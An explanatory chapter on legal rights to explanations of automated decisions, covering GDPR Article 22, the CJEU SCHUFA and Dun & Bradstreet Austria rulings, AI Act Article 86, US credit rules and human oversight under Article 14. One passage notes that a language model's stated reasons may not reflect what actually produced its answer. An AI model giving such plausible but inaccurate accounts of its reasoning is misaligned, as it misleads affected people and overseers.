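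People have further rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR allows these decisions only in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. If a company relies on a contract or the person's consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

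The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The ruling prevents companies from avoiding these duties by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the contract, with each holding the other responsible.

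The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI omnibus, but they hadn't become law by August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation?

Anyone subject to such an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

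The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK asked how the result had been reached.

Dun & Bradstreet scored her and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that disclosing more would reveal a trade secret. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

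An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

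The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. It also can't just give her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since most people couldn't understand either.

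The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Here is an invented scoring rule, with a pass mark of 60:

score = 40 + 5 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

If the company's records show three years at the address and one missed payment, the applicant's score is:

40 + 5 × 3 − 10 × 1 = 45

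The company could explain that six years at the address would have raised the applicant's score to 60, enough to pass. It could add that disputing the missed payment alone wouldn't have helped, because removing it would have raised the score only to 55. If the applicant has actually lived there for six years, they would then know that the error matters and could use the right to rectification to correct it.

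A simple scoring rule makes this easy. It would be much harder for a company that used a language model to decide, because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A plausible reason written afterwards wouldn't describe the procedure "actually applied". The company could change one fact at a time and run the model again, but the model might produce different answers even for an unchanged application.

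Under the same ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant sees. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

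So someone can check a company's explanation even when the applicant can't. But the Court didn't decide exactly what CK should receive. The national court has to settle the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a loan officer seriously considers each case and makes the decision. *Article 86* of the AI Act fills part of this gap with a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

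The deployer then has to explain clearly what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that the AI recommended refusal because of irregular income and that a loan officer agreed after reading the file. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* shows that an introductory note to the Act describes the right as applying to decisions based "mainly" on the AI's output. A bank could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply because its loan officer relied mainly on other information.

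Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also gives only a right to an explanation, so an applicant who wants to contest the decision or correct their data has to rely on other laws. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) argues that Article 86 has potential but that its provisions for enforcement and accountability are weak.

It isn't clear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are. Until those rules apply, a bank could argue that none of its systems is high-risk and that it therefore doesn't have to explain them.

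### Rights of affected people in the United States

Americans have no single equivalent to these European rights. The oldest relevant rule, Regulation B, covers credit. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the minimum score isn't enough. The rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

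"Length of residence" would be an acceptable reason to give if it was one of the actual reasons for the decision. The applicant could check it, but couldn't learn from it that six years would have been enough. A separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people dispute mistakes in their credit reports.

Some states have adopted broader rules:

| State | Main provisions for affected people | Start date |
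|---|---|---|
| Colorado, law passed in 2024 | Reasons for an unfavorable decision, a chance to correct personal data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Originally February 1, 2026, postponed in 2025 to June 30, 2026 |
| California, rules completed in 2025 | Notice before a business uses automated decision-making for significant decisions, information about its logic, and a right to opt out, with exceptions | January 1, 2027 |

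States are still revising laws of this kind, so a company should check the current text before relying on these provisions or dates.

### Available information and better decisions

These laws mostly require that information or controls be available. They generally don't require anyone to check whether people use them or make better decisions as a result.

| Rule | What must be available | What it requires about actual use |
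|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand and override the system | Two people must verify matches from remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| US clinical software test | The basis for a recommendation | Developers may need usability tests "in some cases" |
| GDPR | Personal data, an explanation, and a way to contest | Nothing about whether people understand or use the explanation |
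| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision | Nothing about whether people understand or use the explanation |

The FDA comes closest to requiring evidence about users' behavior. Its guidance acknowledges that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to miss something the software didn't mention. But it doesn't describe what a usability test should measure, so a developer could ask doctors whether they can find and understand the evidence without including any wrong recommendations to see if they notice.

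The difference matters because people often don't use the information available to them, and most don't use source links. A doctor has more reason to check than someone searching the web, but may also have less time. Even when people read the information, it may not help them catch errors.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A regulator could interpret this to mean that a provider needs evidence that overseers catch errors. A provider could reply that the article only requires that overseers *can* catch errors, and that the deployer is responsible for whether they do. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

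### Explanation as a right

Most experiments on whether explanations improve decisions tested people who were deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. CK wanted to know whether she had grounds to challenge a decision that a company had already made about her. There can be good reason to require explanations for people in her position even if experiments haven't shown that explanations improve decisions.

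The Court of Justice bases the right to an explanation on the GDPR's purpose of protecting people's fundamental rights. People can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. On this view, CK would be entitled to an explanation even if explanations had no effect on how accurately companies assess credit.

An experiment that measures only the original decisions would miss this benefit. Suppose an insurer's AI refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. If explanations lead 20 of the 50 wrongly refused patients to appeal successfully, the AI's accuracy doesn't change, but 20 people get treatment they are entitled to. Other patients may appeal against correct refusals, which takes reviewers' time, but a fair procedure has to allow for that.

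Evidence still matters under this argument, because a convincing explanation can discourage a justified appeal. A patient who reads a polished reason for a refusal may give up too soon. Similarly, explanations made participants in Kim and colleagues' study less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

An explanation that misstates the reason for a decision can also lead someone to appeal on the wrong grounds. For example, an insurer might blame a refusal on a missing doctor's request when the real cause is an old plan on file. That patient needs the real reason, a way to correct the record, and a reviewer who can reverse the refusal.
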